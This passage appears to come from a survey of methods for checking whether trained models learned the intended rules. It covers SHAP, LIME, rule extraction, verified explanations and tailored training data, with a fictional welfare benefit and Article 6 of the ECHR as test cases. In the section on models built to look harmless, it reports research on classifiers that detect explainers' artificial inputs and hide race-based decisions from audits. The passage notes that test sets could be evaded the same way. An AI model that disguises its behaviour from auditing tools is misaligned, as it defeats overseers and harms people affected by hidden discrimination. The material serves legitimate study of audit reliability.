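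The Shapley values for a case always add up to the model's output for that case minus its average output, a property that Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy. They prove that, among explanations that add up feature effects, only Shapley values have this property and two others. The first is that a feature missing from the case gets a value of zero. The second is that a feature's Shapley value never falls if the model changes so that the feature's contribution stays the same or grows.

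Calculating Shapley values exactly is rarely practical. With the 64 features of a welfare claim, the sum for each feature has 2⁶³ terms, so SHAP estimates the values. One version, Kernel SHAP, samples sets of features and fits a weighted linear model much as LIME does, but with weights that make the coefficients approximate Shapley values. To get v(S), it usually fills in the features outside S from a sample of background cases, as though the features were independent.

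### The test on the welfare networks

The welfare networks are a rare chance to check such tools, because dedicated test sets had already shown which conditions the networks missed. In *Rationale Discovery and Explainable AI*, Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021) applied SHAP to 500 claims from a type A test file and averaged each feature's influence. Because LIME has no built-in way to combine explanations of single cases, they inspected 120 LIME explanations, ten for each of the twelve combinations of network shape, type of training data and amount of training data. None contradicted the SHAP results.

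The plots they published are for networks with one hidden layer:

| Training data | Score on distance–patient set | Patient type in the SHAP summary | Distance in the SHAP summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 type A claims | 50.05% | Not among the top 20 features | About level with the noise features |
| 50,000 type A claims | 64.44% | High | High |
| 50,000 type B claims | 97.17% | High | High |

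With 2,400 type A claims, SHAP ranked most of the twelve relevant features above the 52 noise features. It gave little importance to patient type and distance, so an expert could see that the network had not learned the distance condition.

Sex was missing from the top 20 too, but that is weaker evidence of a fault. Steging and colleagues point out that sex matters for so few claimants that even a perfect model would give it little influence. If the other five conditions hold, half the claimants are women, and ages are spread evenly from 0 to 100, then for a model that applies the age rule perfectly, the average size of the Shapley value is about 0.46 for age and 0.025 for sex. This rough calculation is also not in the paper. An expert who expected every relevant feature to have a tall bar would wrongly suspect this model.

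With 50,000 type A claims, the SHAP summary no longer revealed a problem. Its tall bars for patient type and distance correctly showed that the network had begun to use both features, which fits its higher score on the dedicated set, but the network used them badly. Someone with only the summary would have concluded that the rationale was sound, just as they would have for the network that scored 97.17%. Steging and colleagues conclude that attribution tools can expose a faulty rationale but cannot guarantee a sound one.

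One of their single-case plots was more informative than the average. It explains the same network's correct decision to grant the claim of the 84-year-old woman, the case from which the age test started. Both LIME and SHAP gave patient type and distance little influence on that decision, although the distance condition depends on them. Steging and colleagues attribute these low values to the difficulty of learning that condition.

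### The same bars for a rule and its reverse

A network can use the right features and get the rule completely backwards without any change in their bars. The following calculation, which appears in none of the papers, shows this for the distance condition. Suppose that half the patients are in-patients, that half the claimants live within 50 miles whichever type of patient they visit, and that the other five conditions hold. The reversed rule grants exactly the claims that the correct one refuses, those for in-patients far away and out-patients nearby. Take a claimant whose husband is an in-patient twelve miles away:

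| Features fixed to this claim's values | Average output, correct rule | Average output, reversed rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Patient type | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Distance | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 | 0 |

There are only two orders. Under the correct rule, fixing patient type before distance changes nothing, and fixing it after distance raises the average from 0.5 to 1:

φ(patient type) = ½ × (0.5 − 0.5) + ½ × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25

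Distance also gets 0.25, by the same reasoning. Under the reversed rule, both features get −0.25. The signs vary from claim to claim, but the size is always 0.25 under either rule. SHAP's summary bars average the sizes and ignore the signs, so they are identical for the two models, even though one model would score 100% on the distance–patient set and the other 0%. Restoring the other five conditions makes the values smaller, but reversing the distance rule still changes only the signs of these two features' values.

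A less drastic error does change the bars. Suppose the model sets its distance threshold at 20 miles instead of 50, and distances are spread evenly from 0 to 100 miles. It decides 70% of the claims correctly, and the bars are 0.34 for patient type and 0.16 for distance. Both features still look important, so the change wouldn't alarm anyone.

Defenders of SHAP can fairly reply that users can keep the signs. In a signed plot of the claim above, the reversed model's bars point towards refusal. An official who knows the rule would see that living near an in-patient counted against the claimant and know that something was wrong. The calculation is therefore an objection to importance summaries, not to every use of SHAP.

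However, a plot of signed values against distance alone looks the same for both models, because under either rule half the nearby claimants get a positive value for distance and half get a negative one. To tell the models apart, the official has to separate in-patients from out-patients, which requires knowing or suspecting that the two features interact. Someone who knows that much could also look at the decision, since the reversed model refuses a claim that it should grant.

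### What a signed value leaves open

A feature's attribution, even with its sign, does not necessarily show how the model's output would respond to a change in that feature. In a model with a single feature, for example, the SHAP value is the output for the case being explained minus the average output. From this value, the user can learn whether the output is above or below average, but not whether it would rise or fall if the feature increased.

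In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a general version that covers every attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its values add up to the output minus the average output. It is linear if, when a model just adds up separate functions of each feature, the method treats each function on its own. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, a method for neural networks that adds up how steeply the output changes along the path from a reference input to the case being explained.

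Suppose a user wants to decide between two hypotheses about the model near a case, for example that the output rises with a feature or that it falls. The user may apply any decision procedure, as long as it relies on the attributions alone. Specificity is the lowest probability, over all models that fit the first hypothesis, that the user correctly sticks with it. Sensitivity is the lowest probability, over all models that fit the second, that the user correctly switches to it. The theorem states:

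specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, which already reaches this limit. The proof works because attributions depend on the model's output for background cases far from the one being explained. Whatever the model does near that case, one can change its output elsewhere until the attribution takes any chosen value. This requires a flexible class of models, such as neural networks, and background data that include values outside the neighbourhood. The proof is for continuous features, though Bilodeau and colleagues explain that it extends to features with more than a few distinct values. In the welfare domain it would therefore apply to age, capital and distance, but not to yes-or-no facts such as marriage.

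Bilodeau and colleagues also examined whether attributions work well on typical models, which a worst-case theorem does not rule out. For a simple family of one-feature models, f(x) = axⁿ − x with a drawn at random, they prove that under certain conditions the attribution has the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular and three image, and used attributions to predict whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output more, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and plain gradients did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did much better than guessing on images.

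Their remedy is to define the question precisely and then query the model directly, many times. For example, with ten features and a model whose output cannot change too steeply, about 20,000 queries are enough to detect more than 90% of the cases in which a 5% change in the features moves the output by more than 1%, with no false alarms. Dedicated test sets are another way to query the model directly.

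*Position* (Karimi, 2026) argues that explanation methods still conflict because the field has neglected causal models, which describe how a system would respond if someone intervened in it. The paper proves that the true causal model is sufficient to answer six basic questions about data, models and decisions. But it defines a correct answer as whatever that model predicts, so the sufficiency part of the result is nearly true by definition. The emphasis on intervention is still useful. A tester can intervene on a network by changing one input and running it again. Advising a claimant is harder, because someone who moves closer to the hospital may also spend much of their capital on the move.

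### When an irrelevant feature gets a high value

An official might instead ask which facts were enough to settle a decision. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, call a feature relevant to a decision if it belongs to at least one minimal set of facts that guarantees the outcome. A set is minimal if dropping any fact from it would remove the guarantee. They show that even exact Shapley values can conflict with this definition.

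Their smallest example has three yes-or-no features:

f = (x₁ ∧ x₂) ∨ (¬x₁ ∧ x₃)

The output equals x₂ when the feature x₁ is 1, and x₃ when x₁ is 0. If x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 and x₃ = 1, the output is 0. The values of x₁ and x₂ alone determine this output, so x₃ is irrelevant, yet its Shapley value is 1/8. If all three features are 1, x₁ is relevant because x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1 together guarantee the output, yet its Shapley value is 0.

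Huang and Marques-Silva then checked all 65,536 possible functions of four yes-or-no features. In 61.7% of them, at least one case had an irrelevant feature with a larger Shapley value than a relevant one, but such cases made up only about 10% of the total. For decision trees trained on six public datasets, the share ranged from 3.1% to 59.4%. A follow-up, *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), extends the proof to functions with any number of yes-or-no features.

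These values are correct as measures of average contribution. Once x₁ = 1 is known, x₃ does not affect the output. Before that, learning that x₃ = 1 raises the expected output from 0.5 to 0.75. The Shapley value of x₃ averages over both situations, so it misleads an official who takes it to mean that x₃ helped to decide this case.

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, trace the problem to v(S) and keep the rest of the Shapley formula. In their main repair, v(S) is 1 if the features in S guarantee the model's decision and 0 otherwise. They prove that a feature's value is then zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant. In the example above, x₁ and x₂ get 0.5 each and x₃ gets 0. The repaired values are hard to compute, even for some kinds of model whose ordinary Shapley values can be computed quickly. A faster variant runs the existing SHAP software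 on a simpler question, whether the model's decision stays the same. On six small decision trees, with 112 possible cases between them, this variant reduced the number of misleading rankings from 43 to none, but it comes without a guarantee.

The main repair would not expose the reversed distance rule. Patient type and distance together guarantee the decision under either rule, so each feature gets a value of 0.5 in both models. Because the repaired values are never negative, even a plot of a single claim would look the same for both models.

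### Models built to look harmless

A company with a discriminatory model might try to hide the discrimination from users, and LIME and SHAP can be fooled because the altered cases they feed into a model often look unlike real ones. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built classifiers that decided real cases by race or gender alone but used an innocuous feature when the input looked artificial. One of their datasets, COMPAS, contains records of 6,172 defendants in Florida. In the simplest version of the attack, LIME ranked the innocuous feature first instead of race in every COMPAS test case, and SHAP no longer ranked race first in 84% of them. But the classifiers built to deceive SHAP departed from the intended discriminatory decisions in 9% to 25% of test cases, depending on the dataset.

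Researchers are still working on defences, such as *SHLIME* (2025). Dedicated test sets could have the same weakness, because a model that can detect LIME's altered cases could also detect an implausible test case, such as a claim from a married ten-year-old. Real claims with a single edited fact would be harder to detect.

### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

Users can object to a feature only if they recognise it as a bad reason. The best-known success of LIME came in a setting where the bad reason was easy to recognise. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a poor classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, including a husky in snow that it labelled a wolf and a wolf without snow that it labelled a husky. Before seeing any explanations, 10 students trusted the classifier, and the two mistakes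 had already led 12 to name snow as a possible cue. After they saw the LIME explanations, 3 trusted it and 25 named snow.

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested what happens without such hints. They trained image classifiers on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs, and planted one of three shortcuts in the training images of a single class: a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They then compared explanations from these models with those from normal models. They tested four attribution methods, including Integrated Gradients, but not LIME or SHAP.

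When the researchers knew about the shortcut and fed in images that contained it, attribution methods picked out the tag and the stripes but were less effective for the blur. When they used only images without the shortcut, as an unsuspecting user would, no method reliably distinguished the faulty models from the normal ones. The attribution methods also highlighted shortcuts in images even when the model did not rely on them.

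In a study with 200 participants, Adebayo and colleagues warned one of two groups about possible shortcuts. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. None of the explanations helped the unwarned group detect a faulty model. The attribution method did not help the warned group either. That group was helped only by a method that measures a model's reliance on a concept the user names in advance, and only when the shortcut was visible.

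*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), a reply from the same year, proposes a different way to compare explanation methods and argues that some of them may be able to detect unknown shortcuts after all. Adebayo and colleagues advise users who already have a visible cue in mind to choose images that contain it and compute the attributions for the class that the cue predicts. Such a user could instead paste the cue onto ordinary images and count how often the model switches to that class, which is how Adebayo and colleagues established which of their models relied on a shortcut.

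## Can the learned rules be read out of the model?

Attribution tools return numbers, but an expert needs rules to compare a model with a statute. In 1993 Bench-Capon tried to get rules from his network by reversing it. He made the outcome the input and the 64 features the outputs, then trained it on claims in that form. Given the outcome "entitled", the reversed network produced a value between 0 and 1 for each feature. A feature with no bearing on entitlement should have a value near 0.5.

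The right-hand column gives each feature's average value among valid claims, scaled from 0 to 1. These averages are not in his paper but are calculated from the feature ranges that Steging and colleagues later published.

| Feature | Output of the reversed network | Average among valid claims |
|---|---|---|
| Married to the patient | 0.995 | 1 |
| Absent from the UK | 0.016 | 0 |
| Five contribution years | 0.797 to 0.920 | 0.83 |
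| Capital | 0.118 | 0.15 |
| Age | 0.779 | 0.81 |
| Highest noise feature | 0.776 | 0.5 |
| Sex (male = 1) | 0.354 | about 0.5 |
| Distance | 0.56 | 0.5 |
| Patient type | 0.409 | 0.5 |

Marriage and absence stand out, while distance and patient type look like noise. The two columns are similar because the reversed network has a single input with two possible values, so the best it can do for "entitled" is to output each feature's average over the valid claims. Successful visitors to in-patients live 25 miles away on average, and successful visitors to out-patients 75 miles. Together they average 50 miles, the same as people picked at random. A list with one number per feature cannot show how distance and patient type combine.

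The value for age is misleading in a different way. It suggests that the classifier used age, even though two of the three original networks granted claims at almost any age. The reversed network learned what successful claimants are like, and they are much the same in type A and type B data, so its list would look similar whichever data the classifier had learned from.

Bench-Capon could recover the capital threshold by varying capital and plotting the output, but he found no way to tell which features to combine, or how. He concluded that a trained network may help test a hypothesis about the rule but is less useful for forming one.

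### Imitating the model with a small tree

*Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1995) presents TREPAN, a program that extracts rules from a trained network. TREPAN feeds cases to the network, records its decisions and builds a decision tree (a flow chart of questions that ends in a decision) that reproduces them. The tree's questions can take the form "are at least m of these n facts true?", according to *REASONX* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026), which describes a tool for querying such trees. This form suits the contributions condition, because TREPAN can establish whether a claimant paid in four years out of five with one question, while a tree that asks about one year at a time needs 14.

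The usual measure of success is fidelity, the share of the model's decisions that the extracted rule reproduces. Like accuracy, it can be high even when the reasons are wrong. Suppose a network applies four of the welfare conditions perfectly but ignores age and distance, and someone describes it with the full six-condition rule. The rule and the network would agree on about 99.8% of type A claims. An expert would see that the rule matches the statute and approve a network that grants the benefit to 25-year-olds. On the age–sex test set, where this network grants every claim, fidelity would be 42.5%.

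The opposite mistake, leaving out a rule the network uses, is more likely in practice. A program designed to favor small trees is unlikely to add age and distance to a tree that already has 99.8% fidelity, even if the network applies both.

*Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) reports how much fidelity can vary between groups of cases. Eshbaugh trained a neural network on California house prices, using only the middle 80% of the income range, and fitted a linear model to the network's outputs. The linear model accounted for about 65% of the variation in those outputs for middle incomes, but only 29% for the lowest tenth. In a second experiment, on medical insurance costs, a linear imitation accounted for 92% of the variation in the network's outputs. The imitation predicted the real costs worse than a linear model trained directly on them, so the small part it missed included what made the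 network predict better.

Some models can be copied exactly. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, describes a method by Vidal and Schiffer for converting a model made of many decision trees into a single tree that gives the same answer for every possible input. But even checking whether a given tree matches such a model is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

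### J-Miner: rules over a language model's internal variables

Imitation is harder when the inputs are texts, because a rule about individual words misses most of what a language model picks up. In *J-Miner*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) instead built rules from variables inside the model. They fine-tuned a small language model (0.8 billion parameters) separately for each of six two-class tasks, such as detecting spam or toxic comments, and extracted a rule from each classifier.

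A language model processes text in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers for every token (a word or part of a word). J-Miner translates these lists into words with the Jacobian lens, which estimates how the numbers at one layer tend to affect the final layer, then uses the model's output step to score every word in its vocabulary. J-Miner keeps the three highest-scoring words for each token at each of the last ten layers, then discards words that appear in the prompt or name a class, such as "spam". Each remaining word becomes a yes-or-no variable, which is "yes" for a message if the word was among the top three for any token at any of those ten layers.

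This produces far too many variables, so J-Miner drops those that are on in fewer than 3% of messages and ranks the rest by

Δ(v) = |π₁(v) − π₀(v)|

Here π₁(v) is the share of messages in which v is on among those that the classifier put in class 1, and π₀(v) is the same share for class 0. The top 16 variables go into a scorecard:

z = b + w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w₁₆c₁₆

Each c is 1 if its variable is on and 0 if not. The rule predicts class 1 if z is above zero. Gao and colleagues fitted the weights w and the constant b to the classifier's decisions, not to the correct labels, and then tested the rule on new messages. In a tweet that called the first *Twilight* film "soooo bad", for example, the variable "amazing" counted towards a positive label, but "bad" and "worse" outweighed it, so the rule labelled the tweet negative, as did the classifier.

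A rule with a single variable reproduced 76.7% of the classifiers' decisions on average, and a rule with 16 variables reproduced 88.8%. Rules built the same way from 16 words in the text reproduced 71.7%.

| Task | Classifier's accuracy | Fidelity, 16 internal variables | Fidelity, 16 words | Classifier's errors that the internal rule reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam messages | 98.0% | 98.3% | 92.3% | 50.0% of 6 |
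| Sentiment of tweets | 90.5% | 84.3% | 62.3% | 68.4% of 57 |
| Formality | 94.8% | 95.3% | 78.7% | 77.4% of 31 |
| Film reviews | 94.5% | 89.5% | 69.8% | 63.6% of 33 |
| Toxic comments | 85.5% | 90.5% | 61.0% | 71.3% of 87 |
| Sarcastic headlines | 88.8% | 75.0% | 66.3% | 55.2% of 67 |

J-Miner would have trouble with the welfare benefit's distance condition, for much the same reason as the reversed network. It ranks each variable on its own, and "in-patient" and "under 50 miles" would each be on about as often in granted claims as in refused ones. Even if it selected both, a scorecard cannot express a rule that requires both facts or neither. Gao and colleagues also fitted short rules made of AND, OR and NOT, but these may use each variable only once, so they cannot express the pattern either. J-Miner could recover the condition only if the classifier had an internal variable for the combination.

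### The cases the classifier gets wrong

Most of J-Miner's fidelity to the classifiers could arise because both usually give the correct label, even if their reasons differ. A rule that always gave the correct label would reproduce 92.0% of the six classifiers' decisions on average, more than J-Miner's 88.8%, without containing any information about how they decide.

The classifiers' mistakes are a harder test because a rule that always gives the correct label would reproduce none of them. The classifiers made 281 mistakes on the test messages, and J-Miner's rules reproduced 186 of them (66.2%).

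With only two classes, a rule that reproduces a classifier's mistake also gets the message wrong, so an inaccurate rule could do well on this test by accident. The published figures imply that J-Miner's rules got only about 10% of the other messages wrong. If their mistakes were unrelated to the classifiers', they would have reproduced about 10% of the 281 errors, but they reproduced 66%. Some of the overlap must come from messages that would mislead almost any method. The word-based rules got about 28% of the other messages wrong and reproduced 50.9% of the errors.

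Gao and colleagues also kept the same internal variables but refitted the weights to the correct labels. These rules reproduced 63.7% of the errors, only seven fewer than the rules fitted to the classifiers' decisions. So the rules reproduced the classifiers' mistakes mostly because of the variables they used, and fitting the weights to the classifiers' decisions added little. In the remaining 95 cases, the rule gave the right answer and the classifier did not, so the rule left out something that affected those decisions.

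### A variable's name may not be its meaning

Gao and colleagues describe the words in the rules as labels for readout events, not as ordinary word meanings. In one comment, the "hate" variable in the toxicity rule came on at the words "dark" and "shameless", so an expert who saw its large positive weight might wrongly conclude that the classifier reacts to the word "hate". Across the six tasks, the word that names a variable appeared in the text in only 9.8% of the cases in which the variable was on. When Gao and colleagues refitted the rules without those cases, fidelity hardly changed (88.6%), but with those cases alone it fell to 63.3%. Similarly, "NOT bad" in a rule means only that "bad" was missing from the readouts.

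To test whether the readouts pointed to text that mattered, they deleted the words where the most influential variable switched on. The classifier's score moved in the direction the rule predicted in about 61% of cases, compared with 48% when they deleted the same number of random words. This is evidence of a loose connection, but deleting a word can switch off several variables at once.

Another of their experiments shows that a system can imitate the classifier's decisions better (fidelity) while giving a worse account of the evidence inside it (faithfulness). They trained a small text model to predict the 16 variables directly from the message and applied the unchanged rule to its predictions, which raised fidelity to 91.1%. When they also trained the text model to match the classifier's verdicts, fidelity reached 93.3%, but its predictions of the variables became less accurate.

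An expert could avoid the naming problem by supplying the vocabulary. In *Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models*, Mirhaji, Krishnaswamy and colleagues (2026) start with rules written by experts, such as one listing the features that identify a green metallic sweat bee. They train a separate detector for each feature and report the expert rule that best fits the detectors' outputs and the classifier's label. The explanation uses the expert's terms, but Mirhaji and colleagues state that it does not reconstruct how the classifier decided. Every rule it can report came from the experts, so its agreement with domain knowledge is not evidence about the classifier's reasons.

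### Explanations with a guarantee

Logic can guarantee an explanation of a single decision, which imitating the classifier cannot. An abductive explanation is a minimal set of facts that guarantees an outcome, the same kind of set that Huang and Marques-Silva used to define a relevant feature. Gomes, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification*, give the example of a network that diagnoses flu from a sneeze and a headache, whatever the patient's age and weight.

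The standard method starts with all the facts of the case and tries to remove them one at a time. For each fact, a solver searches for any possible case that matches the other facts still on the list but gets a different decision. The method removes the fact permanently if no such case exists and keeps it otherwise.

Take the 84-year-old woman whose valid claim served as the starting point for the age test. The table applies the method to two imaginary networks that both grant her claim:

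| Fact | Network that applies all six conditions | Network that ignores age and distance |
|---|---|---|
| Age 84 | Keep | Drop |
| Female | Drop (a man of 84 would qualify too) | Drop |
| Four paid contribution years | Keep | Keep |
| One unpaid year | Drop (four are enough) | Drop |
| Married to the patient | Keep | Keep |
| Not absent from the UK | Keep | Keep |
| £1,569 in capital | Keep | Keep |
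| Husband is an out-patient | Keep | Drop |
| Hospital 74 miles away | Keep | Drop |
| 52 noise features | Drop | Drop |

The sound network's explanation has ten facts, and the faulty network's has seven. An official who saw the shorter list would know for certain that the faulty network would have granted the claim at any age. Patient type and distance, which disappeared from Bench-Capon's list, appear in the sound network's explanation. The age threshold doesn't appear, so a network that granted the benefit to women from 45 would produce the same ten facts.

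Refused claims are less informative because they can have several explanations. For the type A man of 34 from the first experiment, any one of the following guarantees refusal if the network is sound: his age, the fact that he is not married to the patient, his £7,200 in capital, or any two of his three unpaid years. That makes at least six explanations, and the one the method returns depends on the order in which it tries to drop the facts. If it omits his age, the official learns nothing about whether the network uses age.

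The main obstacle is how long the searches take. Gomes and colleagues explained the decisions of a network with six layers of 12 neurons on 180 images of digits, which have 64 features each, as many as a welfare claim. The earlier method took 3,505 seconds, or about 19 seconds per image. Theirs took 376 seconds, or about two per image, because it first calculates the range within which each neuron's value must fall. These ranges often show that a fact can be left out of the explanation, without a full search. For images with 784 features and a network with layers of only eight neurons, their method still took about two minutes per image.

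Each search is NP-hard, and in the worst case its running time grows exponentially. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, study networks with hundreds of thousands of non-linear units, where searches often run out of time. Their method sorts features into those it proved unnecessary, those for which it found a change that alters the decision, and those it could not settle. It also considers only small changes to each feature. If age could vary by no more than five years, the 84-year-old's age would be left out of the explanation even for a network that applied the age rule perfectly. *FAME* (2026) also produces approximate explanations, in its case for a ResNet, a common type of image network, on which exact methods are not feasible.

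### Questioning an extracted rule

Users can query a decision tree for more than the reason behind one decision, whether the tree is the model itself or an imitation of it. In REASONX, State and colleagues turn each path through the tree into a list of linear inequalities. The user writes background knowledge in the same form, for example that a person's age can only increase. The tool combines the two sets, discards any combination whose inequalities cannot all hold together, and returns the rest. It can also find the smallest change that would lead to a different decision.

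In one demonstration, a case has the value 1,100 for one made-up feature and 661 for another. The user fixes the second feature, and the tool reports that the decision would change if the first were above 466 and at most 1,004. When the user fixes the first feature instead, the tool returns "No answer", because no value of the second feature would change the decision.

A user can also leave facts open, which would allow a direct comparison with the law, although State and colleagues do not use the tool this way. An official with a tree that imitates a welfare network could enter only "woman, under 60" and search for a path that ends in a grant. Any such path would describe a group of claimants to whom the tree gives the benefit in breach of the age condition. If there were no such path, the tree would satisfy that part of the condition for every possible claim. Unlike a dedicated test set,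 this check does not require the official to know the other five conditions.

But the result describes the tree, which only approximates the original model. State and colleagues explicitly assume high fidelity, meaning that the tree's predictions closely match the model's. In their example, a tree with three levels of questions matched 92.1% of the predictions of a more complex model of people's incomes. With a gap of about 8%, the tree could easily miss a condition that the model uses, such as one on age. REASONX can therefore also estimate fidelity within the region an answer describes, by generating 10,000 cases there and running the original model on them. The user first has to set every yes-or-no feature and put bounds on the numeric ones, and the generated cases may be unrealistic because the tool ignores correlations between features.

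This would show the official whether the network also grants the claims that the tree wrongly grants. It would not help if the tree applied the age condition but the network did not. The search would then find no region from which to generate cases, so the official would have to test the network directly on claimants under 60 whose claims are otherwise valid.

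## Can a model's reasons be corrected by changing its training data?

If a network grants the welfare benefit at any age, an obvious repair is to retrain it on type B data, in which each refused claim fails exactly one condition. A network that ignores age gets 200 of the 2,400 claims wrong in a type B training set, compared with one or two in a type A set, so training on type B data pushes it much harder towards using age.

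A tailored training set is training data rebuilt with domain knowledge to teach the model conditions it missed. Type B data are the simplest example.

### Retraining the welfare networks

Bench-Capon retrained his three networks on type B claims. The one with three hidden layers never got much above 80%, but the other two scored 97.91% and 98.08% on a type B test, up from 72.25% and 76.67%. The plot for age now showed the correct five-year gap between men and women, but women qualified from 45 and men from 50, both fifteen years too early. The plot for distance was almost exact for in-patients, but out-patients qualified from about 40 miles instead of 50.

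A score of 98% leaves room for errors of that size. Refused claims that fail on age make up only one twelfth of a type B test. If ages are spread evenly, about 24% of those claims come from women of 45 to 59 or men of 50 to 64. Granting them all would cost two percentage points, about as much as these networks lost in total. (This estimate is not in the paper.)

Steging and colleagues repeated the retraining in 2021. These are the average scores for networks with one hidden layer:

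| Training data | Type A test | Type B test | Age–sex set | Distance–patient set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 type A claims | 98.97% | 72.39% | 52.14% | 50.05% |
| 2,400 type B claims | 96.13% | 90.51% | 86.40% | 85.77% |
| 50,000 type A claims | 99.80% | 80.98% | 60.22% | 64.44% |
| 50,000 type B claims | 99.64% | 98.53% | 98.51% | 97.17% |

With 2,400 claims, the improvement is large but incomplete. The score of 86.4% on the age–sex set is compatible with a serious fault, because a model with Bench-Capon's early age thresholds would score 85%. With 50,000 type B claims, the scores on both dedicated sets exceed 97%, and the published plots, for networks with three hidden layers, show the output jumping at the right ages.

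The smaller type B set also raised errors on the type A test from 1.03% to 3.87%. Most of these errors are probably valid claims that the network refused, because invalid claims in type A data usually fail several conditions and are hard to grant by mistake. If all the errors were of this kind, the network refused 7.7% of valid claims, or one in 13.

Whether retraining is worthwhile depends on the claims an agency receives. Retraining lowered accuracy by 2.84 percentage points on the type A test and raised it by 18.12 on the type B test. If half the claims were valid, the retrained network would make fewer mistakes overall if more than about 14% of the invalid claims resembled type B claims and the rest resembled type A. But it would also wrongly refuse more people entitled to the benefit, which an agency might consider worse than paying some who were not.

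### The right to a fair trial

The welfare benefit is fictional, and its conditions are all on one level. In 2023, Steging and colleagues tried tailoring on Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which guarantees a fair trial. *Explainable AI Tools for Legal Reasoning about Cases* (Collenette, Atkinson and Bench-Capon, 2023) provided the rules, which represent Article 6 as a hierarchy of statements called an abstract dialectical framework. Each statement's formula determines whether it holds, based on the statements directly below it.

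In the version that Steging and colleagues used, the verdict is at the top and depends on five issues. Below the issues are 14 abstract factors and, at the bottom, 32 base-level factors. A factor is a legally relevant fact pattern that is present or absent in a case. Base-level factors are answers to yes-or-no questions, such as whether the applicant had time to prepare a defence. All five issues must hold for one verdict, and the failure of any issue leads to the other:

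Verdict ⇔ I1 ∧ I2 ∧ I3 ∧ I4 ∧ I5

Steging and colleagues label a case "violation" when all five issues hold. In Collenette and colleagues' worked example, the same combination leads to "no violation", which makes more sense because three of the issues describe a fair trial. Swapping the labels does not change how hard the rule is to learn.

The networks received the 32 base-level factors and had to predict the verdict. Steging and colleagues generated 5,000 training cases with random factors, half with each verdict, and let the hierarchy decide them. They then applied their earlier three-step method, with a dedicated test set for each issue. A fourth step was new to the method. They used the results to design a tailored training set, also of 5,000 cases, in which every case with a failed issue failed exactly one. They repeated the whole process 100 times and measured performance with the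 Matthews correlation coefficient, multiplied by 100:

| Test | What the issue requires | Original training data | Tailored training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test | – | 99.49 | 99.90 |
| Issue 1 | The applicant is a victim | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Issue 2 | The application is admissible | 99.80 | 100.0 |
| Issue 3 | The case was fair and public | 93.09 | 98.34 |
| Issue 4 | The applicant was presumed innocent | 99.99 | 100.0 |
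| Issue 5 | The applicant had minimum rights | 94.94 | 99.08 |

If a test has equal numbers of both answers and both kinds of error are equally common, a coefficient of 93.09 corresponds to an accuracy of about 96.5%, and 98.34 to about 99.2%. The original networks had therefore missed much less than the welfare networks. Tailoring also raised the score on the ordinary test, whereas it had lowered that score in the welfare domain.

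Steging and colleagues attribute the lower scores on issues 3 and 5 to their complexity. Issue 1 depends on a single factor, and issues 2 and 4 each require three factors to be present. Issue 3 combines six requirements: reasonable time, impartiality, publicity, equality between the parties, access to a court and legal certainty. In Collenette and colleagues' formula, the publicity requirement is met if the hearing was public and there was no reason for secrecy, or if it was closed and there was such a reason. As with the welfare benefit's distance condition, neither fact is enough to settle the matter, which may be partly why issue 3 was the hardest to learn.

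### Small, inconsistent and incomplete data

Real legal datasets are often small and contain mistakes and gaps. Steging and colleagues tested each problem separately, always with flawless test sets.

The training sets ranged from 10 to 40,000 cases. More data improved both the ordinary score and the dedicated ones. Tailored data were better throughout, and their advantage was largest with small training sets.

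To simulate inconsistency, Steging and colleagues flipped a random share of all factor values and left the verdicts unchanged. Tailored data gave a better ordinary score as long as fewer than 30% of the values were wrong, and better dedicated scores up to about 40%. Beyond that the benefit disappeared, and both kinds of network fell to coefficients around zero or below. They consider this acceptable because real datasets rarely have more than 30% of their facts wrong, which would mean about ten wrong factors in every case. But tailoring probably becomes less effective well before that point, because flipping just 10% of the values changes about three of the 32 factors in each case, so many cases designed to fail exactly one issue no longer do.

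To test incomplete data, they replaced a share of the values with 0.5, halfway between no and yes. Scores fell as that share grew, but tailored data still gave higher scores at every level below 100%, where no information remained.

They admit that real imperfections follow other patterns. Wrong verdicts might be more realistic than wrong facts, and facts are more likely to be missing when they are irrelevant to the case, whereas their random gaps affect important and unimportant facts alike.

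### Having an expert explain a few cases

Someone has to know the whole rule to build a tailored training set like these. Argument-based machine learning only requires an expert to give reasons for individual decisions. Možina, Žabkar and colleagues tested it on the welfare benefit in *Argument Based Machine Learning Applied to Law* (2006). Bench-Capon was a co-author, but the co-authors who ran the learning experiments did not know the six conditions.

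ABCN2 extends CN2, a program that learns if–then rules from examples. In one example, a bank manager approves credit for Mrs Brown, who is rich and blond but does not pay regularly. From this case, CN2 might learn to give credit to people with blond hair. An expert can add to the case that she received credit because she is rich. ABCN2 must then produce at least one rule that covers Mrs Brown and includes her wealth among its conditions. It does this by starting its search from the expert's reason and adding only conditions that are true of her.

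The program also chooses which cases the expert should explain:

1. It repeatedly splits the training data, learns from 70% and checks the rules on the other 30%.
2. It picks the case it most often gets wrong.
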